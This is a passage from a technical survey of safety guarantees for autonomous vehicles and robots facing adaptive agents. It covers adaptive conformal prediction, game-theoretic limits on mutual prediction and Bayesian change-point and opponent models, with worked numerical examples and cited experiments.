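They also tested a single simulated robot among recorded pedestrians. In one scene, the robot was in collision for 13 video frames without the correction and for none with the two strictest targets, though it took 19.2 seconds to reach its goal instead of 13.9. Without the correction, it was in collision for 12 frames even when its predictions were perfect, because it did not follow its planned speeds exactly.

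In a second scene, the target for the average loss was −0.1 (the loss can be negative). All four runs with the correction came within 0.02 of the target, but the number of collision frames ranged from 0 to 23, compared with 13 or 14 without correction. Huriot and Sibai state that their method bounds the average loss but does not guarantee collision avoidance.

A loss that counts only dangerous events would tie the guarantee more closely to safety. If the loss is 1 for a near-collision and 0 otherwise, ε = 0.005 allows five near-collisions in 1,000 rounds, plus the start-up term. A learning agent can no longer build up a large allowance through harmless behaviour. But recovery is slow, because it takes 199 rounds without a near-collision to cancel the caution added by one.

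### What a tight average costs

A perfectly calibrated set with an independent 10 percent chance of a miss in each round will miss 100 times in 1,000 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. ACI with a step of 0.05 allows at most 103 misses, so it has to correct for chance misses as if the other agents had changed.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) quantify the drawback of such responses in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*. They require the miss rate after T rounds to be within κ × T^(−β) of α, for every T and every possible sequence. A larger β means tighter control. They then study how well a method that meets this requirement can perform when the data are independent draws from one distribution. They count the rounds in which only one of the two sets, the method's or a perfectly calibrated one, contains the outcome.

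The requirement does not worsen the rate for β up to 1/2, which corresponds to the size of chance fluctuations. Ordinary split conformal prediction disagrees with the perfect set in about √T rounds because it must learn the right radius from data, and a method can meet the requirement with disagreements of the same order. Above 1/2, every method that meets the requirement must disagree in at least about T^β rounds. Over 250,000 rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 6,000 disagreements at β = 0.7, compared with 500 at β = 0.5. At β = 1, the kind of control that ACI with a constant step provides, the error per round does not shrink to zero.

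A simple method achieves the best possible rate. It uses ordinary split conformal prediction unless the next outcome could break the limit. If a miss would break it, the method returns the set of all behaviours, and if a hit would, it returns the empty set. ACI with shrinking steps does worse because every outcome changes its radius. Its disagreements grow as T^((1+β)/2), or about 39,000 in the example with β = 0.7. In 500 simulated sequences of 250,000 rounds, ACI accumulated disagreements faster than the simple method at all three values of β that Gui and colleagues compared.

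There is no safety reason, however, for the car to return an empty set when it has had too few misses. Gui and colleagues also consider separate limits for too many and too few misses, and find that the looser limit determines the rate. Designers can therefore limit extra misses tightly and still keep the √T rate if they accept some excess coverage.

*The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) studies a strict limit of this kind, under which the number of misses may never exceed α times the number of rounds so far. With α = 0.1, the first nine sets must contain every possible outcome. For independent data and under some regularity conditions, the total extra set size needed grows only as log T when the final round T is known in advance. If the designers want to keep the expected extra size low at every round, the total grows as T^(1/3). In both cases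 the average extra size per round shrinks towards zero.

This limit is strict, but any unused allowance for misses carries over, so 900 rounds without a miss could be followed by 100 misses in a row. Liu notes that the limit does not imply coverage within particular kinds of case or over recent rounds.

### Guarantees over short windows

The sum in the ACI proof works for any stretch of rounds, not only one that begins at the start. With a step of 0.05, the level can fall by at most 1.1 over a stretch, which allows at most 22 extra misses, or 32 misses in total over 100 rounds. Lowering the maximum number of extra misses to 5 requires a step of 1/3, and then a single miss at the usual level causes six infinite sets in a row.

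Another repair, with a smaller drawback, is to cap the level at 0.1. With the original step of 0.05, the same sum then gives at most 3 extra misses in any stretch, so at most 13 misses in 100 rounds. The delivery vans could leave the tube at most three times in a row, however predictably they had behaved beforehand. The drawback is that the car can't use the narrower margins that ACI would otherwise allow during quiet periods.

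Neither repair protects the close encounters if they are spread out. If 5 of every 100 rounds are close encounters, all 5 can be misses and the total number of misses can still stay within an allowance of 13.

Other methods guarantee low *regret* over every short window, meaning that their average loss is not much higher than that of the best fixed radius chosen in hindsight. The usual loss grows with the gap between the radius and the actual error. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) shows that low regret does not ensure coverage against an adversary. For example, an agent that always stays 1 millimetre outside the tube causes almost no loss, yet every round is a miss. An extra millimetre of clearance would make those misses harmless, so regret may sometimes be closer than coverage to what matters for safety.

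### Coverage as a repeated game

*Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (Principato and Stoltz, 2026) treats the problem as a game between a predictor and an opponent. In each round, the predictor chooses a level and the opponent chooses an outcome, which produces two numbers, one recording whether there was a miss and the other the length of the prediction interval. David Blackwell's 1956 theory of *approachability* describes when a player can force the average of such pairs towards a target region, whatever the opponent does.

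Principato and Stoltz's strategy reaches the target coverage against any opponent. It also shortens the intervals when the opponent's behaviour is limited, without needing to know the limits in advance. If the data are exchangeable, the intervals are about as short as those from a method designed for exchangeable data. This discourages reaching the average coverage with needlessly wide intervals. It doesn't solve the timing problem, because coverage and interval length are still averaged over all rounds. The strategy also takes more computation than ACI, so they add a more tractable version.

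### A separate count for close encounters

Coverage by group addresses the timing problem more directly. The simplest version gives close encounters their own ACI level, which changes only after a close encounter. The guarantee then applies to those 50 rounds on their own. With a step of 0.05, at most 5 + 3 = 8 of them can be misses, instead of all 50. Good behaviour in ordinary traffic also no longer shrinks the margin at close range.

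Groups may overlap. For example, a close encounter may both happen at night and involve children. Ramalingam and colleagues set the radius to a sum of numbers, one for each group the case belongs to, and adjust those numbers after every outcome. They prove that the number of misses in each group differs from its target by at most the order of √T, where T is the number of rounds. For 1,000 rounds, √T is about 32, so the guarantee is weak for a group of 50 cases. In their experiments, the adjusted numbers grew much more slowly than the proof allows.

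Bastani and colleagues' method guarantees coverage for each combination of group and radius, which also rules out alternating between infinite and empty sets. The coverage error for a combination with n rounds is roughly 1/√n, or 14 percentage points for 50 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the 50 close encounters are spread over several radii, the guarantee for each radius is weaker.

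A group guarantee also requires the car to assign each case to a group before it observes the outcome. The car can classify an encounter as close by its starting distance, but not by whether it turns out to be dangerous. An agent could learn to start at an ordinary distance and then swerve towards the car, and the miss would count against the ordinary group.

The correction can also give other drivers a reason to cause misses. With a separate level for close encounters, three misses in a row make the set infinite for the next seven close encounters, so the car has no feasible route and stops. A driver who wants the car to give way gains from those seven encounters and may learn to cause the three misses.

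## Can agents that learn about each other ever predict each other?

A driver who learns to cause misses so that the car will give way still follows a pattern, so designers who knew how the driver learns could predict the change instead of correcting for it afterwards. But a car that acts on such predictions drives differently, and the driver then learns from the new behaviour. Since the early 1990s, game theorists have studied whether two agents in this position can both learn to predict each other. They found that the answer depends on what each agent believes at the start and on whether the agents gain by being unpredictable.

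Their setting is a *repeated game*. In each round the players choose actions simultaneously, see what everyone chose and collect payoffs. A *strategy* gives the probability of each action after every possible history, so it includes whatever a player will learn along the way. Local drivers who pull out a little earlier each week change their response rule, but one strategy can describe all the weeks. Predicting such a player means working out how that strategy will continue.

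### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who start with a prior over the others' strategies, update it by Bayes' rule, and always choose a best response, meaning a strategy that maximises their expected payoff given their beliefs. A prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually follow. If every player's prior does, their forecasts of the rest of the game become accurate in the long run.

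A grain of truth limits the total error. Suppose the car gives a prior probability of 1 percent to the strategy that a driver actually follows. The car's beliefs then give every sequence of moves at least 1/100 of its true probability. Each wrong forecast tends to shrink the ratio of believed to true probability, but the ratio can never fall below 1/100.

Here, the error in a round means the largest gap between the forecast and the true probability of any event in that round. The expected sum of the squared errors over the whole game is at most ln(100)/2, or about 2.3. The car should therefore expect at most about 230 rounds in which its forecast is off by more than 10 percentage points, however long the game lasts. With a prior probability of one in a million, the limit rises only to about 690. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger result, known as the *merging of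 opinions*, in which forecasts of the entire future approach the truth, not just forecasts of the next round.

However, the bad rounds can come at any time. Suppose the car is 99 percent sure that a driver will always yield, and assigns the remaining 1 percent to the possibility that the driver will yield 999 times and then pull out. If the driver does plan to pull out, the prior contains a grain of truth, but the first 999 encounters give the car no evidence of the plan. In encounter 1,000, the car is still 99 percent sure that the driver will yield.

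Kalai and Lehrer also conclude that play approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the argument for AI agents in two steps. First, learning leads the agents to respond optimally to beliefs that match what they observe, up to a small error. Then a separate result links this situation to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount by switching strategy.

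Even then, the players may hold wrong beliefs about situations that never arise. If the car always gives way, it never learns what the driver would do if the car went first. The designers therefore can't tell from its accurate forecasts whether a bolder policy would be safe.

### Beliefs that exclude the best response

A grain of truth is hard to guarantee when the other player is also learning. In an example from *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003), each player is certain that the other chooses heads with the same probability in every round, but unsure what that probability is. Each player's forecasts would become accurate if the other really behaved this way.

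Suppose two such players play matching pennies. Each shows a coin, and player A wins 1 from player B if the coins match, while B wins 1 from A if they differ. Each has shown heads in six of the first ten rounds. Starting from a uniform prior, each now gives the other a 7/12 chance of showing heads, or about 58 percent. A is therefore certain to show heads and B is certain to show tails, though A gave tails a probability of only 42 percent. Both players switch between certain heads and certain tails as the counts change, a strategy that neither believed possible for the other.

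Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, had already proved that the problem is general. Suppose the players consider some set of strategies possible. One would like this set to have three properties:

- The players can learn to predict any strategy in the set.
- The set contains a best response for each player.
- The set is diverse, so that if it contains a strategy for one player, it also contains simple reactions to that strategy for the other.

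For a large class of games, no beliefs make all three conditions hold at once. In matching pennies, this is true no matter how patient the players are.

The reason is that for any non-random strategy A might use, a diverse set contains a strategy for B that shows the opposite coin every time, which Nachbar calls the "evil twin". Against it, A loses 1 in every round, although A could average zero by tossing the coin. If A could learn to predict the twin, A would notice the losses and change strategy, so the original strategy was not a best response to A's beliefs. This rules out every non-random strategy in the set. It also rules out random strategies, because a random strategy is optimal only if every non-random strategy it mixes is optimal too.

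For example, the set might contain every strategy that remembers at most the last ten rounds. A player can hold beliefs that let it predict all of these strategies, but using the predictions requires remembering more than ten rounds. Raising the limit to a hundred rounds doesn't help, because using the predictions then requires remembering more than a hundred. No forecaster can predict every possible strategy either. For any forecasting rule, an opponent can go left whenever the rule gives left a probability of 50 percent or less, and right otherwise. The forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points in every round.

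Players who are already in equilibrium can predict each other, so Nachbar does not conclude that prediction must fail. The theorem shows that considering a wide range of strategies is not enough to bring players to equilibrium, because their beliefs must already be partly coordinated before the first round. A designer therefore can't make a Bayesian forecast of another learning agent reliable just by including more strategies in the prior.

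### Matching pennies with unknown payoffs

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young let players learn from observed actions by any method, not only Bayes' rule, but assume that players don't know each other's exact payoffs. In their version of matching pennies, the prizes are snacks and drinks, and neither player knows how much the other likes each one. These values are drawn at random from a continuous range, once, before play begins.

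Suppose for now that both players care only about the current round. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A forecasts that B will probably show tails. A wants to match, so A shows tails for certain.
2. If B is also a good forecaster, B expects A to show tails and therefore shows heads. A's forecast was wrong.
3. Every other pair of certain choices has the same problem, because one of the two players loses and would have chosen differently with a good forecast. Both can forecast well only if at least one of them intends to randomise.
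4. A player who maximises expected payoff randomises only when both choices are worth exactly the same. Suppose that winning with tails is worth 1.03 to B, winning with heads is worth 0.98, and losing is worth nothing. B is then indifferent only if B's forecast that A will show heads is exactly 0.98/2.01, or about 0.4876.
5. B's forecast depends on the history so far, and by any given round only finitely many histories are possible. The payoffs come from a continuous range, so the probability that any of these forecasts exactly equals the required value is zero.

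In almost every round, both players therefore choose one action with certainty, and one of them has forecast badly. When the payoffs are nearly symmetric, the loser must have given a probability of about one half or less to the action the other player was certain to take.

Players who care about future rounds are harder to analyse because they can reward or punish each other over time. Foster and Young show that if both predicted well, neither could expect to win much from the other, and both would have to randomise for many rounds in a row. That again requires exact indifference, which has probability zero. Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium requires randomising over all actions, with small random changes to the payoffs. For almost all payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict, meaning that the average squared forecast error does not shrink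 to zero, and play doesn't come close to equilibrium. According to the journal version of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), forecasts are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time".

This does not determine how often a safety bound would fail. A forecast of 55 percent heads and 45 percent tails produces a 90 percent prediction set that contains both outcomes. That set never misses, but it gives no information. A miss occurs only when a player is confident and wrong. In a game like this, a designer can always maintain coverage by accepting a set too large to be useful.

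### Predicting only what actually happens

*The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) argues that players only need to predict the course of play that results when everyone responds optimally to their beliefs. On this view, Nachbar asks for too much by requiring players to be able to predict every strategy in a diverse set.

One of Norman's games resembles two cars meeting at a junction, where one should go and the other should wait. Both cars get a payoff of 2 if the first goes and the second waits, 1 if it is the other way round, and nothing if both go or both wait. If the first car always goes, its evil twin also always goes, and neither ever gets through. But the twin loses as much as the first car does. No driver who responds sensibly would behave like this, so the first car doesn't need to predict it. An opponent causes trouble only if it also benefits from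 doing so, and Norman calls such an opponent an "evil genius". Matching pennies has such opponents, because one player's loss is the other's gain.

Norman proves that if players respond almost optimally and can predict the play that results, they approach an equilibrium. Impatient players still face Nachbar's conflict between predicting and responding optimally if every player would get less by revealing its action first to a self-interested opponent than it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff.

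Matching pennies fails because a player who reveals the coin gets −1 but could secure zero. Rock-paper-scissors fails for the same reason. The junction passes because a first car that reveals it will go gets 2, since the other car's best response is to wait, and this is well above the two thirds it could secure against a hostile driver. For more patient players, the conflict also remains in any of Nachbar's games where optimal play keeps randomising over every action.

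Norman gives a positive result for coordination games, in which the players do best by making the same choice. The players start with uniform priors over all limited-memory strategies. They can randomize their actions until they happen to coordinate, and then keep to what worked. But they must know an upper limit on each other's memory. Without a known limit, an opponent could do something new arbitrarily late in the game.

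Prediction becomes easier even in matching pennies if players don't optimise exactly. Norman points out that *stochastic fictitious play*, in which players respond to past frequencies with some randomness, approaches an approximate equilibrium in this game. The players' forecasts can then settle near 50 percent and be correct, but a prediction set based on them would still contain both actions.

### Agents whose beliefs include agents like themselves

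Another approach is to look for a set of strategies that contains its own best responses. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) starts with a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. The best response to any beliefs over this set is also to cooperate for some time and then defect, so it is in the set. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, means the set no longer contains all its best responses.

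A larger set could include every strategy that a computer program can carry out. But the best response to beliefs over all programs is generally not itself computable, so Leike and colleagues give the programs access to a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?" The program in the question may also use the oracle.

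The oracle avoids a paradox because it may answer at random when the true probability equals p. A program could query the oracle about whether the program is more likely to output 1 or 0, then output the opposite of the answer, much as B does to A in matching pennies. No definite answer would be correct. If the oracle instead answers 1 or 0 with equal chance, the program outputs 1 with probability one half, which equals p for this query, so the random answer is allowed.

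Leike and colleagues use such an oracle to construct a class that contains all computable strategies and the best responses to a wide range of beliefs over the class, so every player can have a grain of truth. If the players must also learn how their environment works, best responding may fail, because a cautious player may never try the actions that would correct a mistaken belief. Leike and colleagues show that players still approach equilibrium if they use *Thompson sampling*, where each player draws one hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and acts as if it were true.

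This does not contradict Foster and Young, because the construction requires a computable environment, including computable payoffs, and payoffs drawn from a continuous range are computable with probability zero. The practical obstacle is that no program can compute a reflective oracle. A program can produce answers that eventually converge to the oracle's, but nobody can tell how long that will take. The players also share one oracle, which keeps its random answers to borderline questions consistent across all of them, and two companies' cars have no such shared oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the construction to larger sets of actions and uses it to build an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy.

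### Being right on average

Forecasters can succeed against any opponent if the standard is lower. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events it gives a probability of 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in the 1990s that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated in the long run against any opponent, even one that knows the method, as long as the opponent chooses before seeing each randomly drawn forecast.

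One way to do this is to keep a record for each possible forecast, such as each whole percentage. If no forecast has been exactly right so far, there are always two neighbouring ones, such as 49 and 50 percent, where the lower has proved too low and the higher too high. The forecaster picks between them at random, weighting the choice so that the expected effects on the two records nearly cancel whichever action the opponent takes. An opponent who wants to do the opposite of the forecast can't tell which of the two the forecaster will pick.

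Calibration guarantees little about any particular round. If an opponent alternates heads and tails, a constant forecast of 50 percent is perfectly calibrated but misses the pattern. Errors can also fall mainly in close encounters, where they matter most, as they can with methods that correct the margin after every error.

An observer who checks only average play can also miss the failure that Foster and Young describe. They note that when players of matching pennies forecast from past frequencies and respond optimally, their long-run frequencies approach those of the equilibrium, although the players never learn to predict each other.

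### Language models in five games

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) applies this theory to language models. Because these models sample their outputs, Kang assumes that each agent draws one hypothesis about the other's strategy from its current beliefs and responds optimally to that hypothesis, rather than computing an exact best response to its beliefs as a whole. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the expected loss from this shortcut is at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. If an agent gives 90 percent probability to one hypothesis and 10 percent to another, this bound is 0.18. If it gives them 99 percent and 1 percent, the bound is about 0.02.

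Kang proves that play between such agents eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game, on almost every course that the game can take. The theorem has several conditions:

- Each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth.
- Each agent considers a finite menu of strategies, and the other's true strategy is on it.
- Every strategy on the menu gives each action at least some minimum probability.
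- The wrong strategies keep differing from the true one, by some minimum amount on average, in the rounds actually played.
- The game is not one of those, such as rock-paper-scissors, that fail Norman's test.

Learning takes longer when the difference an agent must detect is smaller. Suppose a driver yields 66 percent of the time, and an agent starts out considering only two rates, 66 percent and 50 percent, equally likely. The agent typically needs about 90 encounters to become 99 percent sure of the true rate. If the true rate is 52 percent and the alternative is still 50 percent, it needs about 5,700.

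The menu condition is the most demanding. Kang describes the menu as a library of strategy templates, but the other agent's actual strategy is to infer, sample and respond using a library of its own. That whole procedure would have to match one of the templates, which is the difficulty Nachbar identified. The minimum probability causes another problem, because an agent that has settled on one hypothesis gives clearly inferior actions zero probability. Kang suggests adding small random trembles, but then the agents respond only approximately optimally, and the theorem would have to allow for this.

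In the experiments, two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, an open language model, played 200 rounds against each other, with 20 runs per game. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game called the battle of the sexes, and stylised versions of price promotions, helping someone who may stop working, and selling goods of hidden quality. Kang compared choosing an action directly, predicting the next move and then responding to it, and the full method, which samples a strategy and plans ahead. The scores show how often both players' actions in rounds 161 to 180 matched an equilibrium:

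| Test | Direct choice | Predict next move | Sample a strategy and plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any listed equilibrium | 0–64.5% | 100% | 87.8–100% |
| One specified cooperative equilibrium | 0% | 0%, except 100% in the prisoner's dilemma | 92.5–98% |
| Any listed equilibrium, payoffs unknown | 0–60% | 95–100%, except 0% in the helping game | 82.5–100% |
| Specified equilibrium, payoffs unknown | 0–5% | 0% | 71–98% |

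When the agents didn't know the payoffs, they had to learn them from noisy private observations. The results show that a language model can keep to a long-term arrangement if it plans ahead, and that prompting it to predict the next move is often enough to produce some stable pattern.

These experiments are weaker evidence that independent agents can learn to predict each other. Both players were copies of the same model, which makes a grain of truth much more likely. In the tests of a specified equilibrium, the prompt also told each player to "strongly expect" the other to follow it, so the experimenter supplied the coordination of beliefs that Nachbar's theorem shows to be necessary. The scores measure the players' actions, not the accuracy of their forecasts. In the prisoner's dilemma, the looser score counts both permanent cooperation and permanent defection as successes. All five games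 have an equilibrium in which neither player randomises, so none tests the cases that the theorem excludes.

### Which conflicts meet the conditions

Most encounters in traffic resemble Norman's junction. Both sides lose from a crash and each benefits from being predictable, so neither has a reason to hide its plans. The situation is different when one side gains from surprise. An intruder wants to use the door that the guard isn't watching, and the guard wants to watch the door that the intruder will use, so each does worse if the other can predict its choice. Such conflicts have the structure of matching pennies. A strategic agent is in a similar position if it profits from leaving the car's tube wherever the margin is thin.

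A friendly game is not enough either, because the theorems also assume that the same players meet repeatedly. A car may meet a given pedestrian only once. Two companies' fleets meet thousands of times, but their software changes. Kang points out that a learning opponent follows a single strategy as long as its prior, its updating and its decision rule stay fixed from the start. An overnight software update replaces that strategy from outside. The car's beliefs would have to cover both the possibility of an update and what the new version will do.

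The players in these theorems also observe every action correctly, which matters because many cooperative equilibria depend on punishment. In the equilibrium specified for Kang's prisoner's dilemma, players cooperate until anyone defects and then defect forever. If two cars followed this strategy and one's sensors mistook a harmless manoeuvre for a defection, they would permanently stop cooperating.

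An equilibrium can also be stable, predictable and harmful. Kang cites research in which pricing algorithms kept prices above the competitive level without communicating. Each algorithm responded well to the others, and customers paid more as a result. On the road, two fleets might settle into a pattern in which one always forces its way through and the other always brakes hard. Each would predict the other correctly, but that would not make a cyclist behind the braking car any safer.

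## How do Bayesian safety bounds behave when the other agent changes?

A Bayesian bound can adapt to a particular agent within seconds, but only in ways that its model allows. Suppose a car has met another company's delivery van at a junction 200 times, and the van has yielded every time. The car's model assumes that the van fails to yield with some fixed probability, and its prior treats every value of that probability as equally likely. After s yields and f failures, the estimated probability of another failure is

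(f + 1) / (s + f + 2).

With 200 yields and no failures, the estimated failure rate is 1/202, or about 0.5 percent. Under the model, there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below about 1.5 percent.

The van's planner then learns that it doesn't have to yield, because the car always brakes in time. After five failures in a row, the car's estimate is still 6/207, or 2.9 percent, and the upper bound is about 5 percent. The estimate would take 200 failures to reach 50 percent.

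The model assumes one fixed rate for all the encounters, so five failures at the end count the same as five scattered among the yields. Before the first failure, the model's probability of five failures in a row was about one in 3 billion. An engineer who noticed this would doubt the model, but Bayes' rule only moves probability between the rates that the model contains, and none of them describes a van that has changed. A long record delays the correction further. After only 20 yields, the same five failures would have raised the estimate to 22 percent.

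### A narrow interval around the wrong answer

Statisticians call a model *misspecified* if none of its parameter values describes how the data arose. Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the updated beliefs then settle on the parameter value whose predictions come closest to the truth, and that more data generally does not help. For the van, the closest fixed rate is the long-run average. If the van yields 200 times and then refuses 200 times, the model's estimate of the rate will be between about 45 and 55 percent, although the actual rate was 100 percent at first and zero afterward.

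When the model is wrong, the interval still narrows with more data as if the model were correct. In an example from *Robust Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models with Mixed-Domain Data* (2026), a model with the wrong spread produced 95 percent intervals that contained the right value only about 56 percent of the time. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) fitted a straight line to data from a wave. As the sample grew from 15 points to 250, the uncertainty around the line shrank even though the line was wrong.

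One remedy that Jewson reviews is to raise the likelihood of the data to a power w below 1, which makes every observation count for less. With w = 0.1, the 200 yields count as 20, and the initial estimate is a more cautious 4.5 percent. But the five failures then count as half a failure, so the estimate rises only to 6.7 percent. This corrects overconfidence but doesn't make the estimate respond faster when the other agent changes, because it discounts new evidence as much as old.

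### Forgetting old encounters

A model with forgetting gives old evidence less weight than new. Before each update, it multiplies the recorded counts by a factor φ below 1, which gives it a memory of about 1/(1 − φ) encounters. With φ = 0.95, the memory is 20 encounters, and five failures raise the estimated failure rate from 4.5 to 25 percent. With a memory of 5 encounters, five failures raise it from 14 to 62 percent.

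But a limited memory also limits how confident the car can be that the van will yield. With a memory of m encounters, its estimate of the chance that the van won't yield never falls below 1/(m + 2), however reliably the van yields. To get back to an upper bound of 1.5 percent, the car would need a memory of about 200 encounters, which would make it slow to detect a change. A strategic planner can also wait for the car to forget past failures. With a memory of 20, the estimate falls back below 5 percent once the van has yielded another 75 times after the five failures.

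### Allowing for a sudden change

A *change-point model* keeps old evidence for as long as it still seems relevant. Ryan Adams and David MacKay introduced a widely used version in 2007. It maintains a probability for each possible *run length*, the number of observations since the last change. The designer chooses a *hazard* h, the probability that a change occurs before any given encounter. In one form of the method, each outcome updates the weights as follows:

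new weight of run r + 1 = old weight of run r × (1 − h) × P(outcome | run r)

new weight of run 1 = total old weight × h × P(outcome | no history)

The car then rescales the weights to sum to one. If h is 1 percent and every change replaces the van's rate with a new one from the uniform prior, the car estimates the chance of a failure at about 1.5 percent after 200 yields. One failure raises this estimate to 34 percent, because a failure is much more likely from a van that has just changed than from one that has kept its low failure rate.

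Roboticists use related methods. *ARCADE* (2025) keeps a limited number of possible change histories and weights each one's predictions by how well that history explains the data, so a robot's controller can adapt without a fixed alarm threshold.

The hazard is an assumption about how the other agent learns, and a constant hazard poorly describes an agent that learns from the car. The van is more likely to stop yielding after the car has braked for it several times, so its hazard depends on the car's policy. Several vehicles may also change at once. If a company updates its whole fleet overnight, a car that tracks each van separately has to detect the change again for every van.

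### Several types of agent

The model can instead assign probabilities to a few specific types of van. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) treats a type as any program that takes the history so far and returns a probability for each action, so a type can be a learner. The paper extends Kalai and Lehrer's result to show that predictions eventually become correct if the true type is on the list, has a positive prior and stays fixed.

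If the agent switches between types, the standard update can break down completely. In one example, an agent sometimes follows a type that always chooses A and sometimes one that always chooses B. Once it has chosen both actions, both types have zero probability because each has made a wrong prediction, and the beliefs are undefined. Adding the probabilities that a type gave to past actions, instead of multiplying them, solves this example but causes errors in others. Against an agent that always chooses A, it gives the correct type only two thirds of the probability and leaves one third on a type that chooses at random.

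A simpler fix is to give every type a minimum probability. Suppose the list contains a polite van that fails to yield 0.5 percent of the time and a pushy one that fails 95 percent of the time. If the two types start out equally probable, 200 yields make the pushy type so improbable that it would take 114 failures to make it the more probable one. With a minimum of 1 percent, one failure is enough. The table compares the estimated chance of not yielding under each method.

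| Method | After 200 yields | After 1 failure | After 2 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Forgetting, memory of 20 | 4.5% | 9% | 13% | 25% |
| Forgetting, memory of 5 | 14% | 29% | 40% | 62% |
| Change points, h = 1% | 1.5% | 34% | 66% | 83% |
| Two types, 1% floor | 1.4% | 63% | 94% | 94% |

The model that already contains the van's new behaviour recovers fastest. No method in the table warns the car before the first failure, and a 95 percent prediction set would contain only "yields" in every row except the one with a memory of 5.

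*Epistemic Social Learning* (Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that has such a floor and also keeps adjusting the types themselves as data arrive. The opponents in its twelve small games switched behaviour every 200 rounds and occasionally in between. In the periods after a switch, the method scored on average 163 points less than a player who knew the opponent's new behaviour. Three alternatives scored between 187 and 208 points less than that player.

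The alternative with the largest loss was a filter designed to expect switches, although it made the best forecasts of the four. Shukla and colleagues also prove that a model can predict better than another before a switch but adapt worse afterwards. For example, two kinds of driver may behave identically as long as the car always brakes, and differ only when it doesn't. A model that treats them as one kind loses no accuracy until then. The opponents in these games switched on their own schedule, so the results do not cover opponents that change in response to the learner.

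Even opponents that never change can be hard to identify. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) found that when players cannot see everything, earlier methods can fail to converge on an opponent's strategy, even if it is fixed and drawn from a known prior. The paper left changing opponents to future work. A robot can sometimes speed up identification by creating informative situations, as in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), where the robot steers towards moments when a person's choice reveals their goal. A car could do the same by occasionally not braking early, but that exposes people to the risk being measured.

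### Detecting a switch in time

In *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation*, Naik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how much early detection helps by simulating two robot arms sharing a small workspace. Partway through, one arm switched between types such as a helper, which makes room, and a blocker, which gets in the way. Across 1,200 episodes, robots that could detect the switch averaged 1.11 collisions after it, compared with 2.34 for a robot that could not.

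Every detector caught the switch within five time steps, but they differed in how often they met a limit of three steps, or 150 milliseconds. A neural network trained on examples of these switches met it 86 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for a Bayesian change-point detector with a hazard of 1 percent and 30 percent for a Bayesian model of the partner's intentions.

A second test with longer episodes weakens the safety result. The robot without detection had 2.4 collisions after the switch and spent 5.0 steps at close range, about as good as robots with the best detectors and better than some others. With one method, the robot detected 97 percent of switches but spent 13.4 steps at close range, which shows that detecting a change does not ensure a good response to it. The partners also followed scripts, so they could not learn to switch when the robot was most exposed.

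### Inferring how well the model fits

The confidence-aware method that Fisac and colleagues tested with a quadcopter does not need a list of everything the other agent might become. It assumes that a person in situation x chooses action u with probability

P(u | x; β) ∝ exp(β × Q(x, u)),

where Q measures how well the action serves the person's presumed goal and ∝ means "proportional to". If β is large, the model expects the person to take the best action almost every time. If β is zero, every action is equally likely. The robot treats β as its confidence in the model and updates its belief b after each action:

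b′(β) ∝ P(u | x; β) × b(β).

Suppose that for the van, yielding has a Q of 0 and not yielding has a Q of −1. The predicted chance that the van fails to yield is then almost zero at β = 10 and 49 percent at β = 0.05. If the car gives 99 percent probability to β = 10, its overall estimate is 0.5 percent, as in the original example. A single failure moves nearly all the probability to β = 0.05 and raises the estimate to 48 percent.

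The car responds quickly because it still assigned 1 percent probability to the low value. If it had started with equal belief in both values and updated over 200 yields, it would take 15 failures to yield before its belief shifted to the low value. Fisac and colleagues avoid this delay by letting the belief drift slowly back towards uniform between observations, which is also a form of forgetting.

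The experiment used recordings of 48 walks by 16 people, replayed around a simulated quadcopter. When people stepped around a coffee spill unknown to the robot, the adaptive method generally kept a greater distance than versions with β fixed at 0.05 or 10. When people walked to an unknown destination, the distances were similar, but the adaptive robot arrived several seconds sooner. The method assumes that people do not react to the robot, and recorded walks cannot test that assumption.

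In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) made the calculation fast enough to predict one person's movements 125 times a second. They drove a robot at up to 1.1 metres per second around people in a room, and reset the probabilities it assigned to destinations whenever someone left one. They report near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and the people. They also found that people often adjusted to the robot, which made prediction harder.

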